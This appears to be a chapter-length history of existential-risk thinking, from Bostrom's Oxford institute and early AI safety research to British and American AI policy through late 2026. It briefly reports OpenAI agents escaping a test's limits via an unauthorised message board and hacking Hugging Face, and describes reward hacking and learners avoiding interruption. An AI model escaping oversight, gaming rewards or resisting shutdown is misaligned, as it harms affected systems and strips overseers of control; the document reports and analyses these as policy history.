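
Bostrom had joined the Extropians' list in the 1990s, but he also had postgraduate degrees in philosophy and physics. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association to get academics and policymakers to take transhumanism seriously. His 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which transhumanists had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

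Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his examples was a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the worry about such machines to Yudkowsky. Bostrom added the category of existential risk, which made AI part of the same subject as nuclear war and engineered plagues.

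Nick Bostrom kept transhumanist ideas in his academic work, where he sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is sudden extinction, while a crunch can leave people alive but without the chance of ever becoming "posthuman". Few people outside the transhumanist movement would have counted both as existential disasters.

A year later, in a paper called "Astronomical Waste", he argued that transhumanists should put safety ahead of speed in settling space. If our supercluster of galaxies holds 10^13 stars and each could support 10^10 people, then 10^23 people could live there in every century, and far more if computers could simulate human minds. Each century of delay would lose all those lives. But the stars will last for billions of years, and if the future is a billion years long, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much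 as settling space ten million years sooner.

The sum only works for people who think creating happy lives is as good as saving them. The philosopher Jan Narveson, himself a utilitarian at the time, was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The argument about AI doesn't depend on this, since a machine that killed everyone now alive would be a catastrophe on any view. The sum adds a reason to put a small chance of extinction above poverty or disease, and many who reject the sum object to that ranking.

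### Oxford and Cambridge

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow there and had made his case to the university's fundraisers. A small part of the gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, with a few researchers for three years. No discipline yet recognised existential risk as a subject, but private funding meant Bostrom didn't have to wait until one did.

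The main source for the institute's history is a chapter by Ough, a journalist who admires the institute, and Bostrom hosts it on his website. Ough says the early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. Some of the money was public, but the European Union was paying for a project on improving human thinking, not work on AI risk. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist from the Extropians' mailing list, was an early recruit, and Eric Drexler joined later.

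In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covered asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology and included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. The institute had kept the transhumanists and their questions, but not the Singularity Institute's plan to build superintelligent AI, and had added dangers that nobody disputed. Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, credit philosophers at leading universities, above all Oxford, with helping to make transhumanism respectable among scholars. They also distinguish the Extropians, who rejected the authority of states, from transhumanists who wanted global governance of technology, a position that gave officials a role.

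Cambridge followed in 2012, when the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, with AI as its main topic. In a 2003 book, Rees had put Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. But he had always taken human extinction seriously, and gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century, so he could help found the centre without accepting Kurzweil's predictions. His status did not end the criticism, and in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) Price was still answering writers who placed the idea that AI could end humanity at "the fringes of tech culture".

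### From superintelligence to cleaning robots

Bostrom had been writing a book on catastrophic risks in general when its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, which Oxford University Press published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. It kept all four steps of the argument, left out the Singularity Institute's optimism about its own plans, and added precise terms for ideas that had circulated on the lists for years. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. That spring, Stephen Hawking and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had published an article on the same subject with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

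Tegmark and Tallinn had just helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which in January 2015 brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a private meeting in Puerto Rico with people who worried about superintelligence. Thousands of people later signed the resulting open letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. An accompanying list of research priorities included how to check that engineers had built a system correctly, that they had built the right system, and that they could still fix it if they hadn't. The list discussed an intelligence explosion only as one long-term possibility. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it granted about $7 million to 37 projects, some of them at Oxford and Cambridge.

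In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues went further in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wrote that researchers could usually discuss accidents productively without bringing in extreme scenarios. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

| Research problem | What the robot might do | Nearest older worry |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | A machine destroys whatever its goal leaves out |
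| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess so that it can't see it | The paperclip machine |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check its work | People can't supervise a more capable machine |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | The first mistake may be the last |
| Changed conditions | Use methods on a factory floor that were safe only in an office | Good behaviour in a test proves little |

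Researchers also began to study the off switch as a technical problem. A learning program may start to avoid situations in which people interrupt it, because interruptions reduce its rewards. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute proved that one common learning method doesn't have this flaw, because it learns from the best available action rather than the one the interruption forced on it. The proof applied to simple learners and didn't cover a machine that could reason about its own off switch.

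In 2017 Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both spent time at the institute, published work with colleagues on goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. One program learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to do what the first predicted people would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot could do a backflip. Developers later used the same method to train large language models.

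These researchers kept the problem of specifying goals but left out the intelligence explosion and human extinction. They added experiments that could fail, which computer scientists needed to publish and win grants. But a robot breaking a vase is poor evidence that AI will kill everyone, and stopping it from breaking vases wouldn't rule that out.

Computer scientists began to listen partly because of the reframing and partly because neural networks improved quickly from 2012 at recognising images and playing games. Burden and colleagues think that this progress and Bostrom's book together drew in researchers and money. Arguments like Bostrom's had been available to computer scientists for more than a decade and had persuaded few of them, so the progress probably mattered more than the book.

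### Three waves, or one agenda?

Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. They trace the first to Bostrom's 2002 paper and say it grew out of transhumanism and a form of utilitarianism. The second came with effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with one's money and career, which began in Oxford around 2009. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, and chose causes by asking how important, neglected and tractable they were. AI safety scored well because few people were working on it. The third wave brought in researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who don't assume that each catastrophe has a single cause and study how weaknesses in food supply, climate and politics combine.

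Beard and Torres say that the waves overlapped rather than replacing one another. Both knew the field from the inside, and Beard worked at the Cambridge centre, which did much of the third wave's research. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN's disaster-risk office, repeats the scheme but puts Bostrom in the second wave, after a group of worried scientists such as Einstein. Beard and Torres had treated those scientists as forerunners, so the change gives the field a more respectable beginning.

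Gleiberman argues that little has changed. The working paper describes effective altruism as "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", now justified by safety and human welfare but still pursuing goals that include superintelligent AI, space settlement and prediction markets. Some of the evidence is good. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement to give up its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and promise safe, fairly shared technology. But his advice is not evidence that others followed it, or that Yudkowsky was insincere when he abandoned the project he had founded an institute to pursue. Researchers can also work on stopping robots from cheating on their tasks without sharing transhumanist goals such as settling space.

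Publication data only partly support Gleiberman. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found about 10 documents on these subjects in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. They sorted the literature into ten clusters by shared references. One is still transhumanism, but the range of topics has widened, and other clusters cover climate change, pandemics and food security. The founding texts share the most references with the clusters on AI and climate, while most of the smaller clusters are closer to each other than to those texts. But counting papers doesn't measure influence over money or policy. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Oxford institute, and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that the original "techno-utopian approach" is still by far the most influential.

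### Why Oxford closed the institute

By 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute had outgrown the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. Late that year the university stopped it from hiring and raising money. In 2021, during the hiring freeze, the British prime minister quoted Toby Ord, one of its philosophers, at the UN. By June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

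The institute's farewell statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Sandberg recalled that staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the university had already approved. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, was offered money to expand a Covid forecasting project, but the paperwork made it too difficult to accept. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might improve the world.

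Oxford said publicly that it had decided to close the institute after considering the best structures for research, as it regularly does. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had neglected relations with the university.

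The institute's origins also caused it trouble. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Torres, by then a critic of longtermism, had found an e-mail that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the e-mail himself with an apology that called it "disgusting". Some of his colleagues thought the apology made things worse. The university suspended him, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that his apology was sincere.

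Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the e-mail had nothing to do with the closure. The dates support this, since the freeze began more than two years before the e-mail became public. The freeze also began before the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to effective altruism, so the fraud there cannot have been the original cause. Either scandal could still have ended any chance of a rescue. The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject. The Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruists had helped to shape, was in the same faculty and outlasted Bostrom's institute, though its philosophy was more conventional. Four months after the closure, Oxford announced that the faculty would also house a new Human-Centered AI Lab for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with an entirely different staff.

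## Why did governments take up AI risk, back away and return to it?

By April 2024, when Oxford closed Bostrom's institute, Britain and the United States had opened offices to test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. By June 2025 both governments had removed the word "safety" from the offices' names. A year later the Trump administration forced an American company to withdraw its best models, and in November 2026 the British prime minister asked the world to agree that people must always keep control of AI.

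The White House first considered the argument in 2016, under President Obama. Officials held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) fairly summarized the intelligence explosion, including the possibility that people would lose control of their future or die out. Officials accepted the view of most experts in industry that AI able to match people at every mental task was at least decades away. They concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

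They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the worries were justified. It should reduce the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems and fund research on more distant risks. That approach works while the danger is far off, because officials learn from today's systems what they would need to know later. It stops working if the danger requires a measure that today's harms don't, such as checking before release whether a model can evade its operators. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising" because of the recommendation on research.

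Britain went further on paper. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning a very capable machine whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It covered the subject in two pages near the end. The Office for AI, a policy unit, was to coordinate departments' assessments of the risk, which included finding out how much technical expertise the government had.

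### One sentence and a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A week after GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign.

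Politicians responded within days. On 7 June Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister, announced a summit. He had met the heads of the three companies on 24 May, and the official note of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the subjects. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

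The summit met in November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though it did not mention extinction. Sunak also turned a temporary taskforce, which had started with £100 million, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute worked on misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, a concern the White House had set aside seven years earlier.

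President Biden signed an executive order two days before the summit. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used, to tell the government and share its safety test results. The order also covered issues from housing discrimination to workers' rights. It addressed loss of control in its definition of the models marked for special attention, which listed "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department set up an American AI Safety Institute to develop the tests.

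### The retreat

California came close to enacting a law on AI risk, Senate Bill 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm helped draft. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down, and they could have been taken to court if it contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

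Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. (Bareis and colleagues date the veto to August, when the legislature passed the bill.) Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models by their size and cost, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism, but it doesn't explain why he preferred no rule to an imperfect one. The AI companies' importance to California's economy might explain that preference.

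On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing" about it would not win the future. The hosts had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration, though part of Britain's complaint was that it contained too little about national security.

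Supporters of fast AI development called people who feared extinction "doomers". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but several companies' models had stayed close together. That is a real objection to one version of the argument, and Seth Baum had made a similar one years earlier. But a machine can escape its operators' control without being far ahead of its rivals. In October Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would suit the company.

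Governments never backed away completely. A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, New York has passed its own law on frontier models, the industry's term for the most advanced ones. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was meant to remove regulation, but it also directed federal officials to test frontier models for national security risks.

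### What the new names changed

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

| | Before the change of name | After it |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Misuse, loss of control, strength of safeguards, effects on society | Misuse, loss of control and safeguards, plus a team on crime with the Home Office; no work on bias or free speech |
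| American institute | Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; draft guidance on preventing misuse | Voluntary testing with more companies; assessments of Chinese models; a brief to look for foreign influence in AI |

Britain's government dropped its work on bias, which the futurists had never made their cause, but kept the part of the programme that came from them. In July 2025 the renamed institute started a £15 million fund for research on how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, a subject that twenty-five years earlier had been discussed mainly on Yudkowsky's mailing list. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chairman, said that security had been its focus from the start, and its tests before and after the change support his claim.

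The American change went further. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as an end to "censorship and regulations" that he said had been imposed under the guise of national security, and told the centre to help American firms compete. The centre's first prominent assessment after that, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were weaker and less secure than American ones. But the centre kept testing unreleased models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wants such testing to stay voluntary, calls the work rigorous and notes that many of the other leading laboratories have followed OpenAI and Anthropic in taking part.

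### A president changes course

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the public because the model was too good at breaking into computers. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own software first. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

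White House officials drafted an order that would have given the government early access to such models. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left his post, raised concerns. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in the newsletter post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026). He signed a version in private twelve days later. BGR calls it scaled back, whereas Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main difference was that the government would see models up to 30 days before release instead of 90.

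The order concerns computer security. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that it gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, but not CAISI, 60 days to design secret tests of how well a model can attack computers and to set the score at which the voluntary scheme would cover it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that testing what models can do is still a sounder basis for regulation than Biden's order provided. Such testing also partly answers Newsom's objection, because the new threshold would measure ability, while Biden's counted computations.

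Ten days after the signing, the administration went much further than the order allowed. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model with added safeguards, for general use. On 12 June the government used export-control law to tell the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

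Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". Officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone could get round the model's safeguards, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Because the administration already disliked Anthropic, Transformer could not tell whether officials were protecting the public or punishing the company. The law also fit the case poorly, because Trump's officials had abolished a Biden-era export category in May 2025 that would have covered a model's internal data, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

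The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a fragile truce. By then OpenAI had agreed, under pressure, to release its GPT-5.6 models only to users whom the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American companies and hand sales to Chinese ones, as Trump himself had worried in May. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary scheme in early August but never published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, considers the scheme voluntary in name only. Companies had good reason to join after seeing Anthropic lose its product for more than two weeks.

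### From "hoax" to task force

In July several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) describes.

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), and Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026,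 *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). All four men have other jobs, so the force looks more like a committee than an office. Trump has not settled on a position since. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind "guardrails", but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Reuters and Bloomberg.

Congress has several bills and no law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

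| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government may limit how fast abilities grow |

None of these bills would override stronger state laws, whereas a bipartisan draft in June would have temporarily suspended some of those laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, and the most ambitious one, the SAFE AI Act, has only one Republican backer.

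### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's Labour prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Countries would agree that AI must do what people want and that people must be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of criminals. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The £500 million of new money he cited covers the defence of schools, hospitals and councils against cyberattacks as well as the testing of AI.

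The warning had come from the office that Sunak founded. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day. Its leaders told him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, so by their account nobody yet knows how to keep the first promise in the proposed compact. They also said that existing safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports, and that companies were already using AI to build AI. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI, for example, valued one month's work by its research agents at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

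Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Burnham wants an international agreement before any British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Without such a law, the AI Security Institute still needs the companies' consent to test their models. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) thinks the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. The agreement needs both of those countries, Krasodomski (2026) writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI*. China's account of a meeting between Trump and President Xi in November included the words "always under human control", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Agreeing on inspections looks much harder than agreeing on that phrase.

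### Four explanations against the dates

Party politics explains the timing of one reversal, when a Republican president cancelled a Democratic president's order within hours of taking office, but it fits the other changes less well. A Democratic governor had vetoed California's bill four months earlier, a Labour government renamed the British institute, and another Labour prime minister raised the alarm. In the United States, the return to caution began under the same president who had cancelled Biden's order. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) traces it to his June order and a national security memorandum four days later.

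The quality of the argument changed least. Officials in 2016 already understood the idea of an intelligence explosion. They set it aside because they thought the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fear was justified, and that machines were very unlikely to match human intelligence within 20 years. By November 2026, ten years into that period, Burnham was saying that the world was approaching AI that improves itself. Researchers had also seen agents slip out of a test, so part of the argument was now supported by observation. Nothing comparable had happened in 2025 to weaken it.

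The idea that respected messengers persuade governments fits the spring of 2023 well, when Sunak announced his summit eight days after the release of a one-sentence warning signed by Hinton and Bengio. But Sunak had met the company heads before the warning appeared, and similar warnings from Hawking, Musk and Russell before 2016 had not moved the White House. Hinton and Bengio's support also failed to save the California bill. In 2026 Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he spoke, but he also had a letter from civil servants whose job, a result of Sunak's decision in 2023, was to test the companies' claims.

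Government concern rose both times around new AI capabilities or incidents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came before the first period of concern, and Mythos, the Hugging Face hack and a suspected AI-assisted attack on Britain's work and pensions department came before or during the second. Capabilities and incidents do not explain the retreat by themselves, because models kept improving throughout 2024 and 2025. Officials reacted to these improvements differently at different times. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the US administration took it as proof that China was catching up and that America had to go faster. The same administration began asking to see models before release after Mythos turned out to be good at hacking.

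Incidents seem the strongest of the four explanations, but the fear of losing the AI industry to somewhere else was also important. Newsom governs California, where most of the big laboratories are. Britain renamed its institute a month after adopting a plan to revive the economy with AI, and Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for not signing in May. Governments backed away when that fear dominated and returned when an incident gave them a security problem they could not ignore. Hacking made it easier to return, because an administration could act against it without conceding anything about extinction. The Brennan Center (2026) similarly reads the June order as an attempt to reconcile a dislike of regulation with national security risks too serious to leave alone.

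Between the "hoax" remark and the task force, Trump faced news of rogue agents, whistleblower accounts and an election in which voters were uneasy about AI, all within three weeks. Any of these could have been enough to prompt the task force, so the dates alone can't show why it was formed.

### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Many researchers who study AI's effects on society think governments should never have taken up AI risk as a question of human extinction. They argue that officials and journalists who discuss a machine that might one day kill everyone have less time for people whom AI is already harming. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made the point in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

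Bareis and colleagues give the fullest academic version of this argument. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on AI and existential risk from two databases and found many bold claims with little support, definitions that treated machines as people, and few authors who discussed the power of large companies or the infrastructure that AI depends on. They argue that legislators who start from the worst imaginable outcome will neglect monopolies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They cite California's bill as an example, because part of its purpose was to prevent harm from models "not yet known to exist". Some critics they discuss also suspect that AI enthusiasts deliberately promote fear of existential risk.

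The review is good evidence that much of the journal literature was speculative, but it is weaker on policy. Its search dates from September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and excluded conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish most of their experiments. Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policy. But Vance argued the opposite in Paris, and Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of the idea.

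Other concerns about AI lost ground in Washington when worry about extinction went out of favour, though they should have gained if that worry had been crowding them out. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed its provisions on discrimination and workers along with the reporting rule for large models, and he later ordered agencies not to buy AI with "ideological biases or social agendas". The British institute dropped bias from its work and kept loss of control, which looks more like crowding out, but ministers justified the change on grounds of national security and crime.

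In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported an experiment with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophe worried more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. The experiment did not test whether it affects how legislatures spend their limited time and staff.

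Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, raises the separate objection that governments could take the companies' warnings seriously and still let them become a pretext for protecting the leading American laboratories. Secret tests and early access for "trusted partners" make this a practical concern, because firms already close to the government will find it easiest to work under these arrangements.

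By September 2026 the two camps were cooperating, at least formally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed a letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. The signatories described the risks of advanced AI as "plausibly existential" and asked for binding standards, independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. Rules to keep children safe from chatbots came near the end of the letter, among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

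## Who carried these ideas into government, and who paid?

Most of the futurist proposals that won public money had a supporter inside an agency, or a donor who paid someone to work in or near one. These routes differ in what the supporter can do and who pays.

| Route | What the person or donor can do | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Write a call for proposals and choose who gets the money | The agency |
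| Adviser | Put a proposal in front of a minister or president | The government |
| Seconded fellow | Draft memos and bills inside an office for a year or two | A charity, university or scientific society |
| Political appointee | Run an agency, or protect and block its programmes | The government |
| Think tank | Brief officials and train people who may later join them | Foundations and government contracts |
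| Campaign donor | Help elect or defeat the people who vote on laws and budgets | Companies and rich individuals |

### Michael Foster

The Pentagon's betting market began with Michael Foster, a programme manager for quantum computing research at the National Science Foundation. Hanson, who tells the story, doesn't explain why Foster was interested in betting. By Hanson's figures, the contracts would have totalled about $2.4 million if both firms had received their full awards, including the small projects DARPA added in 2003. Foster asked for $8 million more over the next few years but didn't get it.

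Foster could start the research because he needed to convince only a few people at DARPA, but he was too junior to save it.

### Jason Matheny

Jason Matheny stayed in government long enough to become the kind of official that Foster's market lacked. He studied art history at the University of Chicago, then took degrees in business, public health and applied economics, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023). He worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a charity that promotes meat grown from cells. His 2007 paper in *Risk Analysis* argued that reducing the risk of human extinction could be very cost-effective compared with other ways of saving lives.

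Matheny then worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied his testimony to a House committee lists this job only as "Oxford University". The same sentence also lists the World Bank without further detail, so he may just have been keeping it short.

Matheny started the ACE forecasting tournament at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. According to Washingtonian, the 2010 call for proposals asked researchers to improve forecasts by "mathematically aggregating many independent judgments". That wording left open whether people would bet or state probabilities. Matheny told the magazine that people with the usual marks of expertise are typically not the most accurate forecasters. Hanson had made a similar argument for idea futures in 1990.

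IARPA also paid for SciCast, a forecasting market on science and technology at George Mason University, where Hanson taught. Only about 200 people used it each month, and 15 of them accounted for a third of the activity. DARPA's designers had also struggled with a shortage of traders.

ACE went well, and Matheny became IARPA's director. In 2016 he also co-led the White House's plan for federal AI research, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. The Obama administration published the plan alongside the report that advised against basing policy on fears of superintelligence. But the plan included a passage on long-term safety, which recommended research on systems that might rewrite their own software. Many agencies contributed to the plan, so the passage can't be credited to Matheny alone.

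In January 2019 Jason Matheny opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the foundation's money. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, had earlier run the Singularity Institute.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the foundation funded CSET. The foundation thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents, and it wanted someone they already trusted to advise them. After talking to leaders in defence and intelligence, it concluded that they respected Matheny. It worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, and wrote that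 it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

Jason Matheny left the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in March 2021 for the White House, where he held three titles at once, in the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million that August, so it evidently thought the centre was worth funding without him.

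Matheny became president of the RAND Corporation in July 2022. Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND in April 2023, giving $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he chose, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Later gifts brought the total to about $32 million by 2025. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* gives RAND's annual revenue as more than $350 million, so the gifts made up only about 3% of its income over the period. But RAND is funded largely by contracts for particular studies, whereas Matheny could spend at least half of the $32 million at his discretion.

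Two later events may reflect Matheny's influence. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped shape the rules in Biden's executive order requiring companies to report on their largest models. RAND said officials had asked for its advice. The public forecasting site first called Foretell began at CSET while Matheny ran CSET, and moved to RAND after he took over there. He could have arranged the move, but the dates don't show that he did.

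### The founders of Britain's institute

Matheny took more than a decade to get from Oxford to the White House. The people who built Britain's AI Safety Institute got into government in months, because the prime minister had already decided he wanted an institute. In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, argued in a *Financial Times* essay for slowing the race towards "God-like AI". By June the government had chosen him to lead the taskforce that became the institute.

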